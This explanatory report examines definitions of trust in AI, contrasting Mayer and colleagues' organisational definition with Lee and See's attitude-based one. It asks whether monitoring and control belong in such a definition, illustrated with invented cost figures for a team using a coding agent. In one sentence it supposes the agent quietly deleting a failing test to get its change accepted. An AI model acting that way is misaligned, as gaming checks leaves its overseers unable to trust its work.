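# Defining trust in AI systems, and whether definitions should include monitoring and control

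## What do trust, reliance, monitoring and control mean?

Trust is a relation between someone who depends on another party and that party. Psychologists, management scholars, philosophers and engineers all study it. Engineers have applied the word to machines since at least the 1970s, and it is now common in research and policy on artificial intelligence (AI). There is no agreed definition. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether a person trusts an AI system if she checks what it does and can stop it.

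Research on trust in AI cites two definitions more than any others, according to *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) defines trust as an attitude towards an agent, and its definition does not mention monitoring or control.

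### A team and its coding agent

Suppose a small software team hands code changes to an AI agent, a program that reads the team's code, writes a change and submits it without further help. One change in 25 (4%) has a serious fault, and each serious fault that gets through costs the team $2,000. Human review costs $30 per change and catches three in four serious faults. These figures are invented.

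Without review, the expected loss per change is $80, which is 4% of $2,000. If the reviewer can block what she catches, the expected loss falls to $20, and the $30 price of the review brings the total to $50. Review is therefore worth its price on average, even though 97 in 100 reviews turn up nothing serious.

The team is the trustor, the party that trusts, and the agent is the trustee. Not everyone would accept software as a trustee. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". A program that plans and acts for itself might qualify as an artificial agent. Lee and See explicitly include automation as a possible trustee. Naming the task also helps, because the team may trust the agent to write tests but not to work on the payment code. For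 this reason, philosophers usually treat trust as having three parts: A trusts B to do X.

Vulnerability means having something to lose if the trustee fails or acts badly. Here that is mostly the $2,000. If the agent were working on a prototype that the team meant to delete on Friday, almost nothing would be at stake, and on most accounts the question of trust would hardly come up. Some philosophers think trust involves more than exposure to loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting also leaves a person open to betrayal, whereas an alarm clock that breaks only disappoints its owner. It is not obvious whether a coding agent can betray people or only disappoint them.

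Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, while trust is a property of the trustor. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trustor good) and integrity (keeping to principles the trustor accepts). The agent's 4% fault rate concerns its ability. Whether it would quietly delete a failing test to get its change accepted is closer to a question of integrity, if software can have integrity.

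Trust can easily fail to match trustworthiness. If 4% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, a team still has about a 36% chance of seeing 25 changes in a row without one, and it may well then overestimate the agent. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities "calibration", and trust that exceeds those capabilities "overtrust".

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to the system, whatever one thinks of it. A short-staffed team may merge a coding agent's changes into the main code without reading them, even if it has a low opinion of the agent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not highly trust. It argues that researchers should measure reliance separately from trust,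 because scores on trust questionnaires do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

A developer can also trust an agent without relying on it. She may think highly of the agent but still write a two-line fix herself because describing it would take longer. Reliance also comes in degrees. A developer who skims the agent's changes relies on it more than one who reads every line.

### Monitoring, control and the difference between them

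Monitoring is gathering information about what the trustee is doing or has done. Control is being able to change, stop, undo or penalise what it does. Together they make up oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in its working definition of human oversight. Overseers monitor a system by observing its behaviour and outputs against some benchmark, and they intervene, for instance by correcting an output, halting a process or retraining the system.

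Code review usually combines monitoring and control, which makes them hard to distinguish. Reading the change is monitoring, and the power to refuse it is control. Suppose instead that the team merges everything immediately and a developer reads the log of the agent's work the next day. She finds the fault after it has done $2,000 of damage, so she can monitor that change but not control it. If reading the log takes as long as a review, the team now pays $110 per change, $30 for the reading and $80 in expected losses.

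She can still take the payment code away from the agent next week, which gives her control over later changes. Gaube and colleagues call this slower activity "systemic oversight", in which people watch a system over many tasks and then redesign or retrain it.

If the team has a stop button that halts the agent at once, but nobody watches the agent, the team has control without monitoring. The expected loss is $80 per change, the same as without the button.

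In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain why monitoring and control are each of little use alone. They say an effective overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when. She also needs self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who can only observe cannot prevent harm, and a stop button that does not work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option.

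Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, goes further and calls the powers of review and intervention inseparable. This seems right as advice to a designer, and the calculations above support it, but it is too strong as a claim about the concepts. A company can give its staff the logs without permission to block a change, and someone who thinks that checking spoils trust may object to monitoring but not to the power to intervene. Even definitions of "oversight" differ on whether it includes monitoring. Sterz and colleagues class monitoring a system's performance as a separate duty that an overseer may also have, while Gaube and colleagues include monitoring in the definition, although Markus Langer and Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers.

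Control also has degrees. Herrmann illustrates them with a self-parking car. The driver can pause it while small children walk past, take over the steering for a while, or tell it to turn earlier because of a tree. A developer can likewise pause the agent, rewrite part of a change by hand, or cap the size of the changes it may submit today. Sanctions are harder to carry over from people to software, and the nearest equivalent is probably cutting the agent's permissions or dropping its supplier.

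Being able to oversee something is different from overseeing it. A developer who may open and reject every change, but opens none, has the ability and doesn't use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people trust when they cannot yet monitor someone, and also when they could but choose not to out of respect. The phrase about monitoring and control in the definition by Mayer and colleagues refers to the ability. For Herrmann, good design aims to leave that ability mostly unused. If users have to watch an AI system in detail or correct it repeatedly, the organisation would do better to replace or reconfigure it.

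A person can also have an ability formally but not in practice. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Similarly, a developer with three hundred changes waiting by noon is allowed to review them all but can't realistically do so.

### Belief, attitude, intention, behaviour

Definitions of trust disagree about what kind of thing trust is, quite apart from what they do with oversight. Lee and See sort them with a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. All four are easy to find in the team:

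- Belief: a developer thinks that about one of the agent's changes in 25 has a serious fault.
- Attitude: weighing up what she knows, she feels comfortable about leaving work to it.
- Intention: she is willing to merge next week's changes unread.
- Behaviour: on Tuesday she merges one unread.

Writers disagree about whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, some philosophers hold that trusting someone to do something involves believing that she will do it, while others replace that belief with a feeling of optimism. Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness, which is an intention. A few earlier writers identified trust with the act of putting oneself at risk, or with the state of vulnerability that results. The 2019 definition by the European Union's expert group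 on AI, which *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adopts, allows trust to be a set of beliefs, a willingness to depend on another party, or both.

Whether trust is defined as a behaviour or an attitude affects what anyone can learn about it by watching the team. Suppose the developer would happily merge the agent's work unread, but reviews every change because company rules require it. She does not trust the agent if trust is a behaviour, but she may trust it a great deal if trust is an attitude. Lee and See prefer to define trust as an attitude for this sort of reason. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also influence what people intend and do, so defining trust as an intention or an action mixes those influences in with trust.

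Wisniewski and colleagues try to reconcile the two leading definitions of trust, as an attitude and as an intention. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but stays on her usual road. On their account, her words express an attitude. She then weighs that attitude against the risk she sees in the situation and forms an intention, which her driving expresses. They propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention.

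That makes the relation between the definitions clear, but it settles the dispute over the word by adopting one side's definition. They acknowledge that it also leaves a practical difficulty, because use differs from both attitude and intention. Someone may fully intend to use a system but have no time to set it up.

### Four ways a definition can treat oversight

A definition of trust can treat monitoring and control in one of four ways. These categories and their labels are this report's own and don't come from the definitions themselves.

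- A silent definition does not mention oversight.
- An independence definition makes trust a willingness that does not depend on whether oversight is possible.
- An excluding definition implies that a trustor who monitors or controls the trustee does not, to that extent, trust it.
- An including definition counts confidence in the available oversight as part of trust.

Lee and See's definition does not mention monitoring or control. Mayer and colleagues' definition is the model for definitions that treat trust as independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains a cautious version of the idea that trust excludes monitoring and control: past some threshold, "perhaps", the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts them.

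A developer might think well of an AI agent but still review every change it makes, because $30 of her time saves the team an expected $60. If a definition treats trust as an attitude and doesn't mention monitoring or control, she can trust the agent fully while reviewing all its work. She may also trust it fully under a definition that includes monitoring and control, because her confidence that she will catch most faults is then part of her trust.

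Under an independence definition, whether she trusts the agent depends on what she would do if she could not review its work. If she would still hand over the small changes but make the large ones herself, she trusts it partly.

An excluding definition can also give the answer "partly", but for a different reason. Her review misses one serious fault in four, so she still depends on the agent for $20 of the original $80 and may be trusting it for that amount. Under a stricter reading, she would not have even this partial trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work, then secretly follows the car the whole way to make sure. The trust seems to be gone by then. If reading every change is like following the car, the developer does not trust the agent at all.

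## Why does the standard organisational definition mention monitoring and control?

Mayer and colleagues wrote in 1995, when many American companies were handing decisions to self-directed teams, groups of employees who ran their own work. They cite a survey in which 27% of companies were introducing such teams in some part of the organisation. Managers cannot easily observe people who work this way, so Mayer and colleagues conclude that trust must take the place of supervision. They also expected workforces to become more diverse, which would leave co-workers with less shared background to rely on.

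Companies already had ways other than trust to limit the damage an employee could do, such as contracts, reward systems and formal controls. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier researchers who had called legal remedies weak and impersonal substitutes for trust. To study how trust replaces supervision, researchers need a concept that applies both to managers who still supervise and to those who have stopped. This is probably why the definition applies regardless of whether the trusting party can monitor or control the other, although Mayer and colleagues never explain that part directly.

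### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under the standard organisational definition, a person trusts someone if she is willing to be vulnerable to his actions because she expects him to do a particular thing that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control him.

Trust is a "willingness", so it comes before any actual risk. Mayer and colleagues describe a supervisor who takes a risk by letting an employee handle an important account, because the supervisor will face the consequences if the employee mishandles it. A supervisor who is willing to do the same but has no account to hand over may trust the employee just as much without risking anything.

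For Mayer and colleagues, the trustor has to be vulnerable "to the actions of another party", meaning an identifiable party who seems to act with volition. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather. Meteorologists don't change this, because they forecast the rain but don't control it.

The trustor's willingness must also be based on expecting the trustee to do something the trustor wants, so predictability is not enough. If a boss always "shoots the messenger", his staff can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves. The expectation is about "a particular action" because trust is specific to a task.

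Without the words "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party", the definition would still distinguish trust from risk-taking, predictability and a gamble on the weather. But a researcher would not know how to classify a trustor who is willing to be vulnerable only because she can watch or stop the trustee.

### From a probability to a willingness

Mayer and colleagues say that their definition parallels one by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, with vulnerability as the critical addition. In *Trust*, a 1988 collection of essays that he edited, Gambetta defines trust as the probability a person assigns to someone else performing an action that affects her own. In the wording quoted by Open Measure, an online wiki, the person judges this "before he can monitor such action". Gambetta adds an alternative in brackets, "independently of his capacity ever to be able to monitor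 it". The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the same collection, likewise thought trust relevant "before one can monitor" what others do.

If trust is a probability, monitoring comes up because a developer needs to estimate whether a coding agent's change is sound mainly when she hasn't yet checked it. If she puts the chance at 96%, that figure describes the agent and should not depend on whether she can read the change later.

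Mayer and colleagues' phrase is close to Gambetta's bracketed alternative but has no equivalent of his "before". They also changed more than they mention, because they define trust as a willingness. Two developers who both estimate 96% can therefore differ in trust if only one is willing to hand over the work, whereas under Gambetta's definition they trust the agent equally.

The standard organisational definition also mentions control, which Gambetta's definition does not. Control changes how much a trustor can lose, whereas monitoring by itself changes only what she knows. A definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable therefore has to deal with control somehow.

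### How trust leads to risk-taking

The definition belongs to a model of how one person comes to take a risk on another:

1. The trustor has a general propensity to trust people, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait. It matters most when she knows nothing about this particular trustee.
2. She forms a view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Early on she can learn about his integrity from other people, but it takes longer to find out whether he wishes her well.
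3. These perceptions and her propensity together produce a level of trust.
4. She compares that level with the risk she perceives in the situation.
5. If her trust is greater than the perceived risk, she acts. Mayer and colleagues call this "risk taking in relationship".
6. She sees how it turns out, and revises her view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity.

Comparing trust with risk in the fourth step requires a common scale, which Mayer and colleagues do not supply, though they are more careful about separating the two. Trust covers everything about the relationship with the particular trustee, while perceived risk covers the possible gains and losses, and their likelihood, apart from that relationship. They list organisational control systems among the things that affect how risky a situation looks, following earlier work by Sim Sitkin and Amy Pablo.

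So the model already includes oversight as a factor in risk. If a trustor's confidence in her controls also counted towards her trust, the controls would enter the model twice, once by raising her trust and once by lowering the risk. Mayer and colleagues do not give this argument, but it may be the best reason for keeping oversight out of the definition.

### Cooperation without trust

Controls can also make people look as if they trust each other when they don't. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague she does not trust. A powerful manager would clearly punish him for harming her, so she sees little risk in cooperating. Anyone watching might conclude that she trusts him.

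More generally, they argue that people can cooperate without trust if external controls will punish deceit, if the trustor has nothing important at stake, or if the trustee's own motives clearly lead him to do what she wants. In all these cases she is at most slightly vulnerable. They also quote Gambetta's warning that coercion can defeat itself, since it may enforce cooperation in specific acts while making treachery more likely.

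A software team could work with a coding agent in much the same way. It might run the agent on an isolated copy of its system, where no mistake can reach a customer, and have its own developers rewrite anything worth keeping. The team would get some use out of the agent at almost no risk, so the team's behaviour would reveal very little about how much it trusts the agent.

Mayer and colleagues argue that cooperation under strong controls is poor evidence of trust, but it doesn't follow that strong controls are evidence of distrust. The employee might have trusted her colleague completely, and she would have behaved the same way with the same manager watching them.

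### Three interpretations of "irrespective"

The word "irrespective" leaves room for disagreement about a manager who has her developers review everything a coding agent writes. There are at least three things it could mean:

- Her trust is the same whether or not she is able to have the work reviewed.
- Her trust is the willingness that would remain if she lost that ability.
- She trusts the agent only where she has no such ability.

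The ordinary meaning of "irrespective of" favours the reading that trust is the same with and without oversight. A tax that people owe irrespective of income falls on rich and poor alike, not only on people with no income. But this reading must concern what trust consists of, not what causes it. Mayer and colleagues think that controls can affect how trust develops, so they cannot mean that a manager's trust will never change after she introduces reviews.

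Mayer and colleagues' discussion of predictability also gives good support for asking what would remain if oversight disappeared. They consider a party who behaves well because of strong controls, and point out that without the controls a person may be unwilling to be vulnerable to that party. They conclude that predictability is not enough for trust.

These two interpretations are compatible. If the willingness does not depend on oversight, then imagining the oversight gone is a good way to find out how willing a person is. A person can be partly willing, like the developer who would still hand over the small changes without review.

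The idea that trust exists only in the absence of oversight has the weakest support. Gambetta's "before" comes closer to it than anything in the 1995 definition. The best evidence for it is Mayer and colleagues' advice on measurement. They suggest looking for behaviour that combines vulnerability with a lack of ability to monitor or control, and they say researchers should count monitoring negatively because it is a way of not taking a risk. But this advice is about measuring risk-taking, which they spend several pages distinguishing from trust.

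On balance, the article supports treating trust as a willingness that stays the same with or without oversight. A researcher can test for this willingness by asking about the case without oversight.

### How controls bridge a gap between risk and trust

In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis clarified how controls fit into the model. Sometimes a trustor perceives more risk in a situation than her trust makes her willing to take. Controls can reduce that perceived risk enough for her to go ahead without trusting any more than she did before.

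Suppose a manager will accept an expected loss of $40 per change from a coding agent. In the earlier example, the expected loss is $80 without review, so she keeps the work with her developers. Review reduces it to $20, so she gives the work to the agent. Her limit is $40 in both cases. The $30 price of each review does not count towards that limit, because she pays it whatever the agent does.

Managers with other limits would make different decisions about the same agent:

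| Expected loss the manager will accept | Without review ($80) | With review ($20) |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | Keeps the work | Keeps the work |
| $40 | Keeps the work | Hands it over |
| $100 | Hands it over | Hands it over |

Someone who sees the agent work only under review cannot tell whether the limit is $40 or $100. The difference matters when the company considers ending the reviews, and the 1995 definition has the advantage of accounting for it.

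A single dollar limit is cruder than the model because the $80 already includes the agent's own fault rate, whereas Mayer and colleagues keep anything about the particular trustee out of perceived risk. Separating the fault rate from perceived risk gives the same decisions. With one serious fault in 25 changes, a limit of $40 per change means the manager can tolerate an average cost of up to $1,000 per serious fault. The actual cost is $2,000 without review and averages $500 with review, since only one serious fault in four gets through.

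This version also lets us distinguish two reasons for handing over the work. Review reduces the risk by lowering the cost of a fault from $2,000 to $500. If the manager instead came to believe that only one change in 100 has a serious fault, the same $40 would cover faults costing up to $4,000, and she would not need the review. Her view of the agent's ability would have improved, and on the 1995 model her trust would have grown.

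The bridging mechanism is slightly at odds with the advice to count monitoring as a lack of risk-taking. A manager who hands over work and reviews it takes less risk than one who hands it over unreviewed, but more than one who keeps it. If her only real choice is between reviewing the agent's work and not using the agent, reviewing allows her to take a risk she would otherwise avoid.

### Why strong controls might keep trust from growing

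Mayer and colleagues warn that a strong control system could inhibit the development of trust. If a trustee behaves well under such a system, people may attribute his conduct to the controls and learn little about his character. The same reasoning can also help a trustee. Employees might doubt a middle manager's integrity if his latest decision contradicts earlier ones, then stop doubting it when they learn that he was following orders. In 2007 the three authors added that very strong controls leave few situations with any risk.

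The 1995 article also describes a possible spiral, drawing on earlier work by Lloyd Strickland and Arie Kruglanski. A supervisor with little trust in an employee watches them closely. The employee takes this as a sign of distrust and double-crosses the supervisor when there is a chance to. The supervisor expects this and keeps watching. The article proposes these effects without testing them, and experimenters have since looked for them.

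How controls affect trust in a coding agent depends largely on what they let people learn. If automatic tests discard faulty changes without reporting them, the manager sees only how well the agent and the tests perform together. If a reviewer records each fault she catches, the manager also gets evidence about the agent alone. The second arrangement could increase trust even though it involves more monitoring.

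Trust can also grow without anyone first taking a risk. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, give the example of a trustee who visibly improves at an important task. The trustor's view of his ability improves even if she has never depended on him for that task. Similarly, a team could watch an agent's work improve on a test project before giving the agent anything important.

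### Monitoring in the questionnaire

Mayer and Davis wanted to know whether a better performance appraisal system would raise employees' trust in top management. They surveyed production staff at a small plastics manufacturer in the rural American Midwest three times over 14 months. They measured trust with four statements, which employees rated on a five-point scale of agreement.

Two statements concern management's power over the employee. In one, she says she would not let top management influence issues important to her if she had her way, and in the other, that she would let it have complete control over her future in the company. The remaining two concern monitoring. She says she would be comfortable giving top management a task critical to her "even if I could not monitor their actions", and that she wishes she had "a good way to keep an eye on top management". Her trust score is lower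 if she agrees that she wishes she could keep an eye on management or that she would deny it any influence.

The statement about a critical task follows the definition closely, since it asks the employee to imagine that she cannot monitor management. The statement about wishing to keep an eye on management follows it less closely, because someone who would lend a friend her car without hesitation might still like to know where it is. Counting that wish against trust brings the questionnaire closer to an excluding definition, which treats monitoring and trust as opposed. The longer questionnaire that the three authors published in 2007, about trust in a supervisor, also includes a statement about keeping an eye on the supervisor.

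The answers to the four statements in the 1999 study were not very closely correlated. Researchers usually assess this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the correlations get stronger, and they often look for at least 0.7. Mayer and Davis obtained 0.59 in the second survey and 0.60 in the third. The same four-item measure had reached 0.82 in an earlier study of veterinary practices, which asked about different trustees.

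Mayer and Davis attribute the low figures mainly to the shortness of the scale. But the scale was equally short in the veterinary study, so its length cannot explain the difference between the two. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the standardised form of alpha is:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With four items, an alpha of 0.60 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.27, and an alpha of 0.82 to about 0.53. The factory employees' answers to the four items were therefore much less closely related to one another than the earlier answers were.

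Mayer and Davis suggest that researchers investigate whether willingness to be vulnerable has several dimensions. Attitudes to monitoring could plausibly be one of them, because an employee may accept management's influence over her job and still want to see what management is doing. This is only a guess, since they published correlations only between whole scales, not between individual statements.

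The scale also has better evidence in its favour. Among employees who had not yet been through the new appraisal, scores correlated at 0.75 over five months and 0.66 over nine, so people's answers were fairly stable. Average trust rose from 2.87 to 3.24 among the 22 employees who had been through the new appraisal, but only from 2.94 to 2.97 among the 57 who had not. The difference remained statistically significant after Mayer and Davis adjusted for earlier trust, age, tenure, gender and propensity to trust.

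In this study, the employees were the trustors, and management monitored them through the appraisal system. We can therefore infer little from the increase in their trust about how a trustor's trust changes when she starts monitoring the trustee.

### The same idea without the phrase

In 1998 Denise Rousseau, Sim Sitkin, Ronald Burt and Colin Camerer published another widely used definition in *Not So Different After All*. They define trust as a psychological state in which someone intends to accept vulnerability because she has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. They keep the willingness, vulnerability and expectation from the 1995 definition but drop the phrase about monitoring and control, so theirs is a silent definition.

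The omission matters for the manager with a limit of $40. With reviews in place, she intends to accept an expected loss of $20 because she expects the agent to do reasonably good work. That seems to be enough for trust on the 1998 definition, regardless of what she would do without the reviews.

The 1998 wording also makes it harder to exclude an employee who relies on a powerful manager to keep her colleague in line. She has no positive expectations of the colleague's intentions, but she does expect him to behave, and the definition allows expectations about either intentions or behaviour. The threat of punishment rarely removes all the risk, and she may knowingly accept what is left, so she may also meet the definition's requirement of accepting vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues' definition excludes her more simply, because her willingness to be vulnerable depends on the manager's control.

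### Can an AI agent be the other party?

Mayer and colleagues had people in mind when they defined trust. They restrict their definition to trust in an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting and reacting towards her with volition. They also caution that their propositions may not generalise beyond relationships in organisations. Mayer and Davis likewise require a specific, identifiable trustee who appears to act with volition.

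The condition is about perception, so we can apply it without settling whether an AI agent really has a will. A developer may watch an agent choose between two ways of fixing a bug, object to an instruction, and change course when she criticises it. If she sees this as volition, the agent can be a trustee for her. If her colleague sees only a program without a will, handing it a task is more like the farmer's bet on rain.

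Oddly, this means both developers might estimate the same fault rate, accept the same expected loss and hand over the same tasks, yet only one would trust the agent. A company that surveyed its staff about trust in the agent would mix answers about trust with answers about something else, unless it also asked how they perceived the agent.

It can also be unclear who or what the trustee is. Mayer and Davis note that employees of a large company often cannot tell which level of management made a decision, and may come to regard the organisation itself as a trustee distinct from its managers. A coding agent's behaviour similarly depends on the supplier that trained its model and on the colleague who wrote its instructions and set its permissions. A developer who says she trusts the agent may really be thinking of the supplier.

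Oversight could even affect whether the agent qualifies as a trustee. Mayer and colleagues say that a trustee's perceived volition can change with the situation. An agent that is only allowed to choose from a short list of approved commands will probably seem to have less will of its own than one that is free to work anywhere in the code. As well as reducing the manager's risk, tight control might stop her from seeing the agent as something she could trust or distrust.

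Researchers who want to apply the 1995 definition to all AI agents could drop the volition condition. They would then need another way to explain why a developer can trust a program but a farmer cannot trust the weather.

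## How is trust in automation and AI defined?

Engineers began studying trust because of supervisory control, a job that consists largely of watching machines. An automatic system runs a process, such as the flow of liquid through a plant, while an operator sets its targets, reads its displays and takes over by hand if something goes wrong. A pilot flying on autopilot does much the same. The operator can monitor and control the automation from the start, and has to decide how closely to watch it and when to step in.

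These decisions can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the first kind of failure "misuse" and the second "disuse" in 1997.

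Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who developed much of the theory of supervisory control, argued in 1975 that trust might affect how people deal with automation, just as it affects how they deal with each other. According to Lee and See, he later listed robustness and understandability among the reasons to trust an automatic system. An operator can learn about both by watching the system, so monitoring can be a source of trust.

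In 1987 Bonnie Muir applied a theory about couples to machines. According to the theory, partners first find each other predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in each other. Muir expected trust in automation to develop in the same order. But in the process control experiments she and Neville Moray published in 1996, the order was reversed. Operators, who had read a description of what the automation was for, began with something like faith. Dependability and predictability became important later.

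Lee and See explain the reversal by treating the stages as three kinds of information, which people may get in any order. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. For a coding agent, these might be its record of faults, how it makes a change, and the supplier's account of what it is good for. Performance, process and purpose correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model. Automation has no intentions of its own, so purpose refers to its designers' intentions, which avoids the question of whether a trustee must have a will.

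### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable.

They defined trust as an attitude, rather than the intention or behaviour that may follow from it, to separate trust from other influences on whether people use automation. These include workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on.

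Whether people use automation can depend on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators were more inclined to work by hand when they had low trust in the automation and high confidence in themselves. For example, two operators might both rate their trust in a pump controller at 7 out of 10, and each use it only if she trusts it more than she trusts herself. If one rates her own skill at 9 and the other rates hers at 4, the first will run the pump by hand and the second will leave it to the controller. Because they trust the controller equally, the difference in their behaviour wouldn't help an engineer improve it.

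This argument is stronger against defining trust as behaviour than against defining it as willingness. Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from the act of taking a risk, and a researcher can remove some of the other influences by asking an operator what she would be willing to do when her workload is low. Defining trust as an attitude also has a drawback, because an operator may count as trusting a controller highly even if she would never let it run anything. Lee and See could attribute her refusal to self-confidence or workload, but her trust would then have no practical consequences.

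### The missing phrase about monitoring and control

Lee and See quote the 1995 definition in full, including the phrase about monitoring and control, and call it the most widely used. They group it with other definitions of trust as an intention, and object to the whole group because they think trust is not an intention. Their own definition keeps the emphasis on vulnerability but leaves out the phrase about monitoring and control, and they give no reason for the omission.

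The move from intention to attitude does not explain the omission by itself, since Gambetta used a similar phrase while defining trust as a probability. Supervisory control may explain more of it, though this is only a guess. An operator who sits at the displays with the manual controls in reach has little use for a definition that disregards her ability to oversee.

Lee and See also write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical", much as Mayer and colleagues had said of self-directed teams. This does not conflict with the omission, because the sentence describes a use of trust rather than defining it. An operator can have the same attitude to a controller that she watches all day and to one at a remote site, but the attitude matters more at the remote site, where she has less other information to rely on.

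Leaving monitoring out of the definition lets researchers test whether trust affects how often people monitor automation. Lee and See cite Muir and Moray for the idea that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so that they miss occasional faults and their trust keeps growing. If trusting a machine meant not monitoring it, the claim that people monitor trusted automation less would be true by definition.

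Oversight still has some relevance to the 2004 definition, which requires uncertainty and vulnerability. If a reviewer could catch every fault in a coding agent's work, instantly and for free, the team would have almost nothing to lose and trust would hardly matter. Real reviewers miss things, so some vulnerability remains. Oversight can therefore remove the conditions in which trust matters, but its presence is not evidence for or against the attitude itself.

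### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See recommend that designers aim for appropriate trust rather than simply more trust. They describe how well trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. We can quantify these by treating a developer's trust in a coding agent as the percentage of its changes she expects to be free of serious faults. This is a simplification, because an attitude also includes feelings.

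If 96% of the agent's changes are sound, a developer who expects 96% has well-calibrated trust, because her trust matches what the agent can do. A developer who expects 99% overtrusts the agent, and one who expects 90% trusts it too little, which Lee and See call distrust.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one agent gets 98% of its changes right and another gets 78%. A developer who expects 90% from the better agent and 86% from the worse one underestimates the gap between them, which is 20 percentage points rather than four. Her average expectation matches the true average of 88%, so a researcher who checked only the average would miss the problem.

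Specificity concerns which part of a system a person's trust applies to, and when. Functional specificity concerns the parts. Suppose 80% of an agent's changes are tests and 20% are payment code, and that 99% of the tests and 84% of the payment code are sound. Overall, 96% of the changes are sound. A developer who expects 96% for everything trusts the agent slightly too little with tests and far too much with payment code.

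If each serious fault costs the team $2,000, an unreviewed test costs $20 on average and an unreviewed payment change costs $320. A $30 review that catches three in four serious faults in either kind of work prevents an average of $15 in losses on a test and $240 on a payment change. Reviewing everything costs the team an average of $50 per change, including the faults that get through, while reviewing only the payment code costs $38.

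People can distinguish between similar automatic controllers when deciding how much to trust them. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in others that worked independently of it.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. Lee and Moray found that trust has inertia. A fault has its largest effect at once, and the rest of the effect spreads out over time. They could describe this with a first-order differential equation, and their time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. In its simplest form, the solution to such an equation is:

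*T*(*t*) = *C* + (*T*₀ − *C*)e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *T* is trust, *T*₀ is its starting level, *C* is the system's new capability, and the time constant *τ* measures how slowly trust adjusts. Suppose an update reduces the share of the agent's changes that are sound from 96% to 88%, and a developer's time constant is four weeks. She still expects about 91% after four weeks and about 89% after eight, so she overtrusts the agent throughout, but by a shrinking amount. Actual trust is less regular. Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour affects trust disproportionately, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one.

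A developer can hardly keep her trust in an agent calibrated without monitoring it. If she never reads the agent's payment code, she has no easy way to find out that it is worse than the tests. But when an operator takes over by hand from automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, she can no longer see how well it would have done. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust does not fully recover when an unreliable controller improves. So monitoring can make trust more accurate without being part of what trust is.

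### How AI researchers use the two definitions

AI researchers often study trust without defining it. Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, examined 23 articles and recorded how each one treated the concept:

| Treatment of trust | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Uses Mayer and colleagues' definition | 4 |
| Uses Lee and See's definition | 2 |
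| Gives its own definition | 1 |
| Discusses the concept without defining it | 8 |
| Does neither | 8 |

The organisational definition is more common in these six articles, but six are too few to settle which is more popular. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), however, cite other reviews in *To Trust or Distrust AI* for the claim that Lee and See's (2004) definition is the most common in research on trust between people and AI. They chose it partly because it emphasises vulnerability and can apply to any kind of AI system. They don't mention monitoring or control among their reasons.

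Bach and colleagues conclude that researchers should pick a definition that suits their context instead of comparing definitions. But it is hard to pick one without comparing them, and their own article shows what can be missed. They describe trust in technology as a willingness to be vulnerable irrespective of the ability to monitor or control. A few sentences later, they add that people who feel in control of a complex system often misunderstand how its parts affect each other. They do not discuss how this relates to their definition, though the misunderstanding matters a great deal if someone's willingness to use AI comes from feeling in control and very little if it is independent of control.

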